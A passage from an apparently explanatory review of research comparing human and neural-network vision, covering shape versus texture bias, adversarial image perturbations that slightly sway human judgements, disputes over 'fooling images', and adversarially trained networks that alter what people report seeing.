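People had slightly lopsided confusions in about 85 of the 120 category pairs. The networks had them in about 64, but the average difference was more than three times as large. The network that called almost every very noisy image a bottle is an extreme example. But the category that networks wrongly chose most often changed with the distortion, and it changed more often than it did for people.

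Training on distorted images did not reproduce the human pattern. In the last two groups of networks in the table, this training made the asymmetries even weaker than people's, but they still occurred in fewer pairs than people's did. This difference is not visible in an overall asymmetry score, on which these networks fell within the human range.

The result for strength is more reliable than the one for breadth. Breadth counts even tiny differences, so it rises with the number of trials, and individuals scored lower on it than people did as a group. But each person's average strength was between 0.024 and 0.043, while no standard network scored below 0.121. The standard networks did not differ significantly from people in accuracy, so the number of mistakes can't explain the difference in strength.

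Caglar and colleagues repeated the analysis on 15 newer models, combining all strengths of each distortion. Every family of models still had fewer but stronger asymmetries than people. The models with the best error consistency, including CLIP, had a breadth of 0.495, compared with 0.923 for people. A model can therefore fail on many of the same images as people and still confuse categories differently.

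It is less clear that this pattern affects robustness. In simulations that controlled for accuracy, Caglar and colleagues found that broad, weak asymmetries preserved more information about the true category than strong, concentrated ones. But in the data from people and real networks, most of the link between asymmetry and preserved information disappeared once they controlled for accuracy.

### Shape and texture

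The best-known explanation for these differences is that people recognise objects mainly by shape and networks mainly by texture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this explanation with cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture match different objects. When they showed a standard ResNet-50 a cat with elephant skin, its top answer was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%, followed by a lemur and a black swan.

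Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. People score 0.96 and a standard ResNet-50 about 0.21. But the network's bias towards texture can be avoided without changing its design. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues trained the same design on ImageNet photographs repainted in random styles, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and it learned to rely on shape. In a later measurement, a network trained on such pictures scored 0.81.

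Some newer models score nearly as high as people, or higher. The table shows results for the 17 image sets from 2021, as compiled in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026). ViT-22B is a very large vision transformer, and Imagen is an image generator that researchers adapted to classify pictures.

| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
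|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.87 | 0.26 | 80% |
| A large CLIP model | 0.60 | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 71% |
| The same CLIP model, given blurred images | 0.96 | 0.37 | 72% |

A strong shape bias does not guarantee human-like mistakes. Imagen and ViT-22B have a much higher shape bias than the unblurred CLIP model, but their error consistency with people is similar to that model's.

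Researchers had suggested that Imagen resembled people because it had learned to generate images. Wolff and colleagues noticed a simpler possible reason. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels and so loses fine detail. When they blurred the test images for CLIP, without retraining it, its shape bias rose to the human level and its error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.37.

The researchers think blurring images makes machines' mistakes more like people's because the human eye and early visual processing also remove fine detail, particularly when people see an image for only 200 milliseconds. The amount of blur that worked best roughly matched measurements of human sensitivity to detail at that duration. Some of the difference in mistakes may therefore come from what reaches the brain rather than how the brain recognises objects.

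Blurring also lowered CLIP's accuracy from 78% to the human level of 72%, which by itself allows a higher error consistency. On these image sets, the highest possible error consistency is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and this maximum falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Wolff and colleagues conclude that a machine much more accurate than people will generally not make the same mistakes.

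The shape-bias score ignores every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. A model that chose the shape on 96 images, the texture on four and neither on more than a thousand others would score the same as people. The images also may not separate the two cues cleanly. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples in which the supposed texture still contains outlines of the object it came from.

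In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed shape, texture or colour information separately instead of forcing a choice between shape and texture. They found that convolutional networks relied mostly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts of an object, and that newer designs and training methods reduced this reliance. If they are right, the original contrast between shape and texture was too simple.

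### Does a stronger shape bias make a model more robust?

A difference between people and machines need not explain why one is more robust. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested for such a link by comparing shape bias with accuracy in 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. They measured accuracy on ordinary photographs, on distorted or especially difficult photographs, on sketches and other artistic versions, and under adversarial attack.

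Networks with a stronger shape bias did worse on ordinary photographs. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with higher accuracy on sketches and artistic versions, but not significantly with robustness to distortion. Among adversarially trained networks, resistance to attack peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5. These results do not support a general rule that relying more on shape makes a network more robust.

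Gavrikov and Keuper's results don't rule out a causal role for shape. Their main analysis covered one network design, the adversarially trained networks had nearly identical training settings, and shape bias might help in combination with something else. They also found that networks able to use some fine detail tended to do better on every group of tests except adversarial attacks. Blurring removes such detail, and the blurred CLIP model made more human-like mistakes but was less accurate on distorted images.

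## Can changes designed to mislead machines also mislead people?

When people are shown images designed to fool a network, they lean slightly towards the same wrong answer as the network. The effect is detectable even when no colour value in a photograph changes by more than 2 of 255 steps, although people still recognise what the photograph shows. Researchers disagree more about images that look like nonsense to people but that a network confidently labels as familiar objects.

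### Brief glimpses of altered photographs

Elsayed and colleagues designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, each fitted with their artificial retina. A perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool one that wasn't used to design it, and might also affect a human brain.

The photographs showed cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph of a cat, a program looked for a change that would make the networks answer "dog", and the reverse for dogs. No colour value could change by more than 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. Changes of this size are large by the standards of research on machines, and people could see them on the screen. But the researchers judged that somebody with plenty of time would generally still recognise the original animal or vegetable.

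Thirty-eight people took part. Each photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by a mask of ten high-contrast random patterns shown for 20 milliseconds each. People then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The exposures were short enough that people made mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a small effect could show up as a change in accuracy.

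People were less accurate on the altered photographs than on clean ones, possibly just because the alterations made the photographs worse. Elsayed and colleagues used their upside-down perturbations to check this. On two networks not used to design the perturbations, the upside-down ones changed the answer for fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

The upright perturbations also caused more mistakes in people. Most participants were less accurate with them than with the upside-down versions: 22 of the 35 who saw cats and dogs, 16 of the 24 who saw spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who saw vegetables. When Veerabadran and colleagues later published these data as their Experiment 1, they reported an average difference in error rate of between 4 and 9 percentage points. A general loss of image quality can't explain this difference, because both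 versions add equally strong noise.

An upright perturbation lines up with the picture, so it might hide the details that distinguish a dog from a cat, such as the outline of the ears. The upside-down control does not rule this out. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that many of their perturbations disrupted the edges of objects, which could make a dog harder to recognise without making it look more like a cat.

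To address this possibility, another condition showed people a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation of up to 40 steps designed to make networks answer either "cat" or "dog". People still had to choose "cat" or "dog", though neither was correct. Hiding parts of the aeroplane would not favour one answer over the other. Yet in all three groups of images, people chose the perturbation's intended category more often than chance. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes, and reliable for people's quicker answers but not for their slowest ones. The perturbations therefore contained something that people associated with the intended category. But because neither answer fitted the picture, even a faint resemblance could have decided the choice.

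Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their images fool people who are short of time but not people with unlimited time, and offered two explanations involving feedback in the brain. But their evidence about unlimited time was weak, coming mainly from looking at the images and from an email survey in which 13 participants judged a spider that others had often taken for a snake. Veerabadran and colleagues later showed the cats and dogs to 50 people with no time limit, and found error rates of 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with upside-down ones. Extra time did not remove the difference, though the researchers accept that some of it may come from hidden detail rather than a resemblance to the wrong animal.

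### Smaller changes and unlimited time

When a photograph clearly shows a dog, people say "dog", and weaker signals in the image are unlikely to affect their answer. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this problem by placing two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asking people which looked more like a given category. Both copies contained the same dog, so the dog gave people no reason to prefer either. People could look for as long as they wanted.

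Veerabadran and colleagues designed the perturbations to mislead six networks, changing each colour value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. Because participants would see the images on their own screens at home, each perturbation had to keep working when the image was tilted, shrunk or shifted. Between 389 and 396 people took part in each of the main experiments. Each person made 104 choices, including eight with an obvious answer, and the program ended the session of anyone who failed these checks.

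Experiment 2 showed people two copies of a photograph of, for example, a cat. One copy was perturbed to make the networks more confident that it was a cat, and the other to make them less confident. People had to pick the more cat-like copy. This is a natural question when the photograph shows a cat, but a perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the image.

In Experiment 3, the photograph showed something other than the category in the question. One copy of the photograph had a perturbation towards that category, and the other had the same perturbation flipped from left to right. The two perturbations had the same size and texture, but the copies with the unflipped one looked more distorted. The researchers checked further and found that people had not simply been choosing the more distorted copy.

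Experiment 4 provides the best evidence that the perturbations suggest particular categories. People saw two copies of the same image, such as an omelette, one perturbed to make networks classify it as a cat and the other as a truck. In some blocks of trials they were asked which copy was more cat-like, and in others which was more truck-like. Their choices changed with the question, in the direction that the networks predicted, which wouldn't have happened if they had always picked the sharper or noisier copy. The weakness of this design is that an omelette doesn't look like a cat or a truck, so people may have interpreted the question in different ways.

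People chose the predicted copy about 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in Experiment 2, and 5 to 7 points more often in Experiments 3 and 4, averaged over the four perturbation sizes. The effect appeared for every category tested and grew with perturbation size. A few unusual images did not account for it, and the most noticeable perturbations did not have the strongest influence. The pairs that most affected people also tended to most affect a network not used to design the perturbations, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.29.

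People were mostly unaware of this. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

In Experiment 5, people compared two copies of a photograph, each with a perturbation of up to 16 steps towards the same category. One perturbation came from convolutional networks and the other from vision transformers. People clearly preferred the transformers' versions. These perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects in the photograph, and people's preferences correlated weakly with how much edge structure each perturbation contained. In a separate version of Experiment 4, however, the two types of network biased people by similar amounts (51.5% for convolutional networks and 52.5% for transformers), and the difference was not statistically significant. Features of one particular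 network design therefore cannot be the main reason the effect carries over to people.

### How big is the effect?

With changes of at most 2 steps, people in Experiment 4 chose the predicted copy on 52% of trials, while a network that had not been used to design the images chose it on 85.3%. If the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were 50/50 guesses, it determined about 4 in 100 of the people's choices and 71 in 100 of the network's.

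Percentages of this kind are hard to compare because they can't go above 100. Researchers who study perception often convert them to a measure of sensitivity called d′. Suppose each copy gives the observer an impression of how cat-like it is, and that this impression varies at random. Then d′ is the average difference between the impressions from the two copies, divided by the standard deviation of the random variation. For a choice between two options it is

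d′ = √2 × z(p)

where p is the proportion of predicted choices and z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so that z(0.5) is zero.

| Observer | Predicted choices | z(p) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52% | 0.050 | 0.07 |
| Network not used in the design | 85.3% | 1.049 | 1.48 |

By this measure, the network was about 21 times as sensitive as people to the same perturbations. The formula assumes that the two impressions vary independently and follow normal distributions with the same spread. It also assumes that the observer always chooses the copy with the stronger impression, with no preference for left or right and no careless answers.

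Some of these assumptions are doubtful here. Two nearly identical pictures probably don't produce independent impressions. The network's d′ reflects only differences between photographs, while a person's also reflects variation from one moment to the next. The figure of 21 is therefore only a rough guide to the difference.

People would have to have been extremely careless for that to explain why they were less sensitive than the network. If they had guessed on a tenth of trials, their rate on the others would have been 52.2%, and their sensitivity (d′) would have risen only from 0.07 to 0.08. To match the network on the trials where they didn't guess, they would have had to guess on about 94% of trials, which is hard to reconcile with the attention checks. The network had another advantage, though, because it was probably much more similar than a human brain to the six networks used to design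 the changes.

These figures measure a bias in a forced comparison, not how often people misidentify a picture. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single altered images and asked them to name the category, people made relatively few mistakes, even with changes of 16 steps. Networks usually misclassify such images. Some informal evidence suggests stronger effects on people. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an audience that misread two photographs, altered by at most 8 steps, the same way a model did. But this was a demonstration with selected images and a short list of answers.

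Even a small bias could matter if it affected enough people. In a talk called *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both studies, presented the result as a reason to worry about AI systems that manipulate people. The experiments tested whether people find one of two pictures more cat-like, and do not establish such a danger. Veerabadran and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a perturbation could make, for instance, a politician's face look more trustworthy.

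### Patterns that only machines seem to recognise

An image can also fool a network without being made from a photograph. A program can make one kind of "fooling image" by generating patterns, keeping those that a network labels most confidently, and repeatedly varying them. Some results are regular arrangements of lines and colours, while others look like television static. A network may label one of them "baseball" or "armadillo" with more than 99% confidence. The researchers who introduced these images called them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

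Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested that description in eight online experiments. In seven, they told people that a machine had named each image and asked them to work out the machine's answer. In Experiment 3b, people instead said what they thought the image was. Besides the fooling images, the experiments used handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with misleading surface textures.

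In the table, the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance comes from Zhou and Firestone. The average agreement, the percentage of answers that matched the machine's, comes from a reanalysis in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers.

| Experiment | Average agreement | Agreement expected by chance | People above chance |
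|---|---|---|---|
| 1: patterns, machine's label or a random one | 74% | 50% | 98% |
| 2: patterns, machine's first or second choice | 62% | 50% | 91% |
| 3a: patterns, 48 labels | 10% | 2% | 88% |
| 3b: patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10% | 2% | 90% |
| 4: static, eight images to match to labels | 29% | 12.5% | 81% |
| 5: altered digits, nine options | 16% | 11% | 89% |
| 6: photographs with a patch, two labels | 73% | 50% | 87% |
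| 7: textured objects, two labels | 60% | 50% | 83% |

The two measures give very different impressions. In Experiment 3a, 88% of people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict, but on average they gave its answer for only about five of the 48 images. Someone guessing at random would match it once on average, so anyone who matched it at least twice counted as above chance, as did half of those who matched it exactly once. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of people guessing at random would pass this test. They also found that all 335 people in Experiments 3a and 3b agreed with the machine on fewer than half of the images.

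Firestone replied as a reviewer of *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, in comments that the journal published with the paper. He argued that if blindfolded people would score 45%, a score of 88% is further above chance than it would be with a baseline of 50%. He also pointed out that agreement was still above chance in all eight experiments in the new analysis. This was enough to support his and Zhou's original conclusion that the images are not totally unrecognisable. It does not settle how similar people and machines are, because people can agree with a machine reliably more often than chance and still disagree with it about most images.

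Agreement also varied a good deal between images. For 21 of the 48 patterns in Experiment 3, it was no better than chance. It was highest for a few images that looked like the object the machine had named, including a pattern that resembles a chain-link fence. Such images are poor evidence that people share a machine's strange mistakes, because the machine may not have made a mistake.

An independent reanalysis, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, found a more specific problem with the digits in Experiment 5. People answered "8" so often, whatever the machine's answer was, that much of the apparent agreement may have come from people avoiding other digits. The reanalysis also looked at each person separately in the television-static experiment and found that only 8.4% did significantly better than chance. Each person gave only eight answers, too few to reveal a modest ability,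 so that figure is less damaging than it looks. But all eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so people could also have improved by ruling out images they had already used.

### Changing the answers and the images

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people had been making educated guesses. A bright orange curve that a network labels "volcano" might lead someone to choose "volcano" over "bagel", but it could equally suggest a missile, a cigarette lighter or a table lamp. In the first of five experiments, each with 200 people, they showed ten of the earlier patterns, each with the network's label and three alternatives. With random alternatives, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared some visible feature with the pattern, that fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. The network had assigned its label with more than 99% confidence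 while choosing from 1,000 labels, including all of these alternatives.

Firestone objected that this comparison was biased against agreement because the researchers, who have human vision too, were able to pick alternatives that other people found convincing. He and Zhou had never argued that the machine's label would be a person's first choice out of 1,000, and their own Experiment 2 had already shown that agreement falls when the alternatives are better. This is a fair defence of their conclusion, but it doesn't rule out the explanation that people were making educated guesses. Firestone accepts that they were, and suggests that the networks may be doing something similar.

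The next experiment used the same categories with different images. For each of ten categories, such as "penguin", a separate group of 100 people picked the pattern that looked most like the category and the one that looked least like it, from patterns the network had labelled with equal confidence. Other people agreed with the network's labels well above chance for the best patterns and below chance for the worst. If the network and people recognised penguins in the same way, every pattern that the network confidently labelled a penguin should also have looked like one to people.

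The type of image mattered too. With ten possible answers, agreement reached 26% for patterns made to fool a network trained on ImageNet, but was close to the chance level of 10% for patterns made to fool one trained on handwritten digits. Dujmović and colleagues then generated their own images, which looked like television static, by following a network's gradient until the network was more than 99% confident. People saw three of these images alongside photographs of a category and chose the image that matched. Their agreement was at chance, and no single image did significantly better. Firestone acknowledged that performance in this experiment was at chance.

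Agreement between networks did not help either. The last experiment used 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks had labelled the same way. People agreed with the networks well above chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly below chance when the alternatives shared visible features with the pattern. People agreed with one another more than they did with the networks. By contrast, for photographs with small perturbations, Elsayed and colleagues had suspected that fooling many networks was a key to influencing people. An image can fool many networks because it exploits something they share with each other but not with people.

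### Performance and competence

A person may be able to detect information in an image even if they don't respond to it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a system knows or can work out, and performance is what it does in a particular situation. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that appears to float than at one resting on a surface, which shows that they know more about gravity than their clumsy hands let them demonstrate.

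Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't speak English, but that could be because their vocal tracts are unsuitable, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which suggested that his vocal tract wasn't the only limitation.

The eye's limited resolution is the obvious obstacle to comparing people with image classifiers, but the display can be one too. Some adversarial perturbations are too small to change any value on an ordinary screen, so the viewer sees exactly the original image. A person's failure to react to such a change is not evidence about how the brain recognises objects. Firestone cites Elsayed and colleagues in support, because perturbations designed to survive an artificial retina did affect people.

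Later experiments weaken this piece of evidence. Elsayed and colleagues had thought the artificial retina important after examining different versions of a single cat photograph. Veerabadran and colleagues could not detect a reliable increase in human bias when they included it, and concluded that it was not essential. Dujmović and colleagues object more broadly that the same program produced some patterns that people could interpret and others that they could not, and there is no reason to think that only the second group depended on invisible detail. Networks also fail when someone changes an object's colour or pose, which people can see. The limits of the eye can therefore explain why people miss some perturbations, but not why they ignore visible changes.

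Another obstacle is the choice of answers. A person can call a pattern "grey bars on a swirling background", but a network has to pick one of its labels. Zhou and Firestone compare this to seeing a dog in a cloud, which looks like a dog although nobody thinks it is one. These classifiers have no way to express that difference, so "crossword puzzle" may only mean that no other label fits better. Giving people a similar list of labels makes the comparison fairer in this respect, but it also makes it hard to tell whether they recognised something in the image or just ruled out the other labels.

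Tests with a limited choice of answers can reveal knowledge that people don't report. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, studied garbled recordings that a speech-recognition program could understand but that nobody in an earlier study could transcribe. When they played each recording forwards and backwards, people could tell which version contained speech. In other experiments, people could complete familiar phrases and solve simple sums heard in this form. Completing a phrase requires some grasp of the words, which is more than guessing from a superficial resemblance.

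The distinction applies to machines as well. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites research in which extra task demands hid abilities that models had. A poor result for people or machines may therefore come from the test, and researchers can check this by removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether the difference goes away.

### Shared signals with different weight

When researchers removed such obstacles for small perturbations, people and networks did show a shared sensitivity. People had unlimited time, the original object could not determine the answer, and in Experiment 4 their choices followed whichever category the question named. This is better evidence of shared information than people's success with fooling images, which often depended on the alternatives offered. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that networks and people both pick up subtle statistical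 patterns in natural images, such as combinations of edges and textures that tend to accompany cats. That would explain why networks of quite different designs could predict people's choices.

The side-by-side comparison kept the object itself from obscuring people's sensitivity to the faint signal. In ordinary viewing, the omelette dominates what people report, whereas in a network the faint signal outweighs it. This difference in weight is a large part of what makes people more robust, even if people and networks are sensitive to the same signal. Firestone's distinction helps show that the information can reach the brain, but it doesn't make human judgement any less stable.

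According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), earlier comparisons generally found systematic differences between people and models under both brief and unlimited viewing. Veerabadran and colleagues propose, but did not test, several reasons why networks give so much weight to faint signals. These include training on still photographs that lack the variety of everyday experience, and training only for classification, whereas human vision serves many purposes.

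The 52% figure is also a lower bound on people's sensitivity, because it comes from one method of attack with changes of 2 steps. Other networks may be better guides to what people respond to. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people often misclassify small photographs altered to fool the best adversarially trained networks.

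## Can a small change to an image overturn what people see?

Perturbations designed with standard networks shift people's choices by only a few percentage points. Adversarially trained networks are much better at finding changes that people respond to. Gaziv and colleagues used them to alter photographs of animals so that about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. Those answers may not have been mistakes, because the altered pictures could really have come to look like something else.

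### Searching for the changes

Gaziv and colleagues had two reasons to expect that adversarially trained networks would help. Changes that fool these networks often look meaningful to people, and the networks' internal activity resembles activity in the primate ventral stream more closely than a standard network's does.

The researchers used a standard ResNet-50 and three versions trained on perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1, 3 or 10. They altered each photograph using projected gradient descent, with no human answers guiding the search. One altered version pushed the network away from the correct category towards any other, and eight more each pushed it towards a specific wrong category. The nine categories were dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

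The 119 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each image appeared at the centre of the screen for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen. People then chose one of nine labelled buttons, with no time limit. Unlike many laboratory experiments, this one did not use backward masking. Exposures from 100 to 800 milliseconds gave similar results.

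### How far people's answers moved

The 90% figure is for perturbations with an L2 length of 30, designed with the network trained at a budget of 3. The direction of the change mattered far more than its length. Random noise of the same length raised the error rate only from 11.6% on clean photographs to 13.4%, according to the study's supplement, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

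The choice of network mattered just as much. Perturbations from the standard network barely affected people at any budget up to 30, although they easily fooled a second standard network. Perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3 affected people more than those from the network trained at 1. Training at 10 did not increase the effect further, and the resulting perturbations disrupted people's answers less relative to their size.

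When the program aimed at a particular category and the change to the image had a length of 30, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine buttons. When the program aimed at two categories at once, such as frog and bird, people's answers often split between them.

For comparison, Gaziv and colleagues blended each photograph with a random photograph from the target category, using the same limits on the length of the change. At lengths up to 30, people named the target no more often than for unaltered photographs. The researchers estimated that blending needed a length of 47 before people named the target 10% of the time, whereas changes made with the best network needed only 9.

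Blending is a weak baseline, however. Two photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a change of length 30 covers less than a quarter of the distance between them, and much of that change alters the background. A skilled photo editor limited to the same length could use all of it on the animal. The study did not test this, so it shows that the network's changes are efficient compared with blending, but not whether they are efficient compared with deliberate editing.

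Gaziv and colleagues also tried other starting images, all at a length of 30:

| Starting image | Answers naming the target category |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the original collection | 60% |
| Photographs of the same kinds of animal from elsewhere | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs, including some from social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

The method therefore doesn't need a photograph of a similar animal. Noise may have given the highest figure because it contains no other object to compete with the new one. For some categories, though, the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing.

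The target could also be an animal outside the original nine, such as a koala or an octopus. For these targets, the program computed the network's average internal response to 60 photographs of the animal and altered the starting image to produce a similar response. People still tended to choose the target animal, but less often than in the main experiment.

### People and networks under the same test

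A perturbation typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as it disrupted the surrogate, a second adversarially trained network of the same type. The gap was much larger for standard networks, whose perturbations disrupted other standard networks but left people almost unaffected.

By this measure, people are more robust than the adversarially trained network, but not vastly so. The factor of two applies to one network design and one way of searching for perturbations, and it could shrink as models of human vision improve.

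### Fooling the viewer or changing the picture?

If a program adds enough dog-like features to a photograph of a frog, a person who answers "dog" may be describing the altered picture correctly. Gaziv and colleagues count that answer as an error, which assumes the picture still shows a frog.

The changes are visible, but that alone doesn't rule the images out as adversarial examples. Elsayed and colleagues pointed out that if adversarial changes had to be imperceptible, nobody could make an adversarial example for people, because changing what a person thinks a picture shows means changing what the person perceives. However, they also assumed that a small perturbation leaves the true category unchanged, which is harder to defend when most people report a different animal.

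*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* interprets a similar result in the opposite way. The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, until it kept 74% accuracy under strong attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. In a small study, they then asked people to label images that had fooled the network. They estimated that the original label no longer fitted about 10% of all the attacked images. For example, one picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to people after the attack. The researchers called these images "invalid" and treated them as a flaw in the test rather than as human error. On this view, a network that gives such an image a different label may be right, and even a network with human-level robustness would score only about 90%.

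Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, treat this kind of agreement as a goal for machines. They argue that a successful attack on a good network should alter the features people use to recognise the object, such as a monkey's face, so that it would also affect people and be easier to detect. They compared attacks on 283 networks with maps of the image regions that people found useful for recognition. Attacks on more accurate networks generally needed larger perturbations, but those perturbations matched the human maps less well. They did not test whether the altered images misled anyone. But if they are right about what a good network should do, the 90% figure is partly a success for the adversarially trained network, since it found changes that matter to people.

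Gaziv and colleagues reply that the program did not simply replace one picture with another, because a change of length 30 is well below the typical distance of about 130 between two photographs. This is true, but the distance between photographs is a lenient standard for calling a change small. Two photographs of the same dog can be far apart because of differences in lighting or background, which don't affect the category.

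A change with a small L2 length can still add a real object to a picture. An editor given the same L2 limit of 30 could make changes whose squares add up to 900. If each affected value changes by a quarter of the full brightness range, the square of each change is 0.0625, so the editor could change 14,400 values, or 4,800 pixels. That is an area about 69 pixels square, nearly a tenth of the image. By this rough calculation, a small animal of moderate contrast would probably fit and still be recognisable.

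Showing the pictures for longer can help tell the two explanations apart, because it gives people more time to correct a mistake. Someone who has mistaken a stick for a snake will usually notice on a longer look, while someone looking at a good drawing of a snake will keep calling it a snake. The effect did not fade at longer exposures, which favours the view that the pictures themselves had changed. But the longest exposure was less than a second, and nobody asked the participants whether they could also see the original animal.

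People's judgements changed a great deal, so a claim about robustness doesn't depend on who was wrong. People keep the same category for random changes up to a length of 30, but the results refute the assumption that they do so for every change up to that length. The results don't establish that people misperceive the altered images.

### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos set a stricter test for a human adversarial example. They note that an attacker can take any image a machine classifies correctly, choose any other category, and find a tiny perturbation that makes the machine give that answer. In their example, changing each pixel value in a photograph of bananas by no more than 1% of its range makes a standard ResNet-50 answer "baseball", "power drill" or "African crocodile", depending on which the attacker chose. They conjecture that no such change would make a person see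 a crocodile, because people rely heavily on shape and tiny changes can't alter an object's outline much.

Wichmann and Geirhos say they would love to be proved wrong, and describe what would convince them that a small change can overturn what people see. People would look directly at altered images of bananas for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". No pixel value could change by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method would have to work on arbitrary images, so visual illusions, which depend on particular pictures, would not count. Neither would images that were already hard or ambiguous. They reject the 2018 results of Elsayed and colleagues because those experiments used related pairs, such as cats and dogs, and showed images so briefly that people were right only about 75% of the time even on unaltered ones.

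Gaziv and colleagues' experiments avoid these two problems. People were right on about 88% of the clean photographs, and many of the changes were between animals as different as a dog and a crab. The tests with arbitrary photographs attempted changes almost as large as turning bananas into a crocodile, though every target was an animal. It is still uncertain whether any image can be made to look like any category. An average of 60% could mean that most pictures can be made to look somewhat like most categories, or that some can be changed completely and others hardly at all. Gaziv and colleagues use the word "wormholes" for small changes that take an image into another category, and suspect that most images have several but not one for every category.

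The results fail the requirement on size. A limit of 0.01 per value allows an L2 length of at most 3.9, and a length of 30 is nearly eight times that. Even the length of 9, at which people named the target 10% of the time, is more than twice the limit. The smallest perturbations of Veerabadran and colleagues, at 2 of 255 steps, were within the limit, but they moved people's choices only from 50% to 52%. No experiment so far has produced a large effect with a change within the limit, so the conjecture stands.

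The conjecture distinguishes people from standard networks, but less clearly from the best adversarially trained ones. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, one such network, Swin-L, classifies 79.7% of clean photographs correctly and 62.3% under a strong attack with a limit of 0.016 per value. The attack therefore overturns only about a fifth of the network's correct answers, even though the limit is larger than 0.01 and any wrong category counts as a success. Such a network still has weaknesses that people may lack, but it doesn't meet the definition either, because an attacker can't make it assign an arbitrary image to an arbitrary category within that limit.

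### Do the same changes work on everyone?

Gaziv and colleagues left open which of these changes affect everybody and which affect only some people. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, studied such differences between people using handwritten digits. They used an image generator to make digits that looked like real handwriting but that one network would read as, say, a 3 and another as a 7. After excluding 154 people who failed attention checks, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people.

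People disagreed about more than half of the images. For close to 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits, although often nearly everyone chose the same one. When the researchers trained networks further on these answers, a network adjusted to one person predicted that person's choices about 5 percentage points better than one adjusted to the whole group. They then used pairs of these personal networks to generate new digits intended to make two particular people disagree, and these worked better than a random baseline.

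These images are ambiguous by design, so Wichmann and Geirhos would not count them as adversarial examples. They do suggest that an attacker who targets one particular person may be able to change what that person sees more than a perturbation designed for the average viewer would. Other researchers have used the approach to target brain activity directly. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) describes subtle image changes that steer activity late in the primate ventral stream.

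### Using the changes to teach

The same method can make an object easier to recognise. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) altered photographs of animals from 16 categories to raise an adversarially trained network's score for the correct category. They showed photographs to 62 people for 17 milliseconds each. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% on those with changes of length 20. Three ordinary methods of improving contrast and lighting made no significant difference to accuracy, although they changed the images more.

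Talbot and colleagues then used the method to teach people unfamiliar categories: four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and benign or precancerous colon tissue. People classified 128 training images and learned the right answer after each one. The L-WISE group started with images that were easy for the network, altered by changes of up to length 8 to strengthen the correct category. The images gradually became harder and the changes weaker, and the last quarter of training used unaltered images. Everyone then took a test on new, unaltered images.

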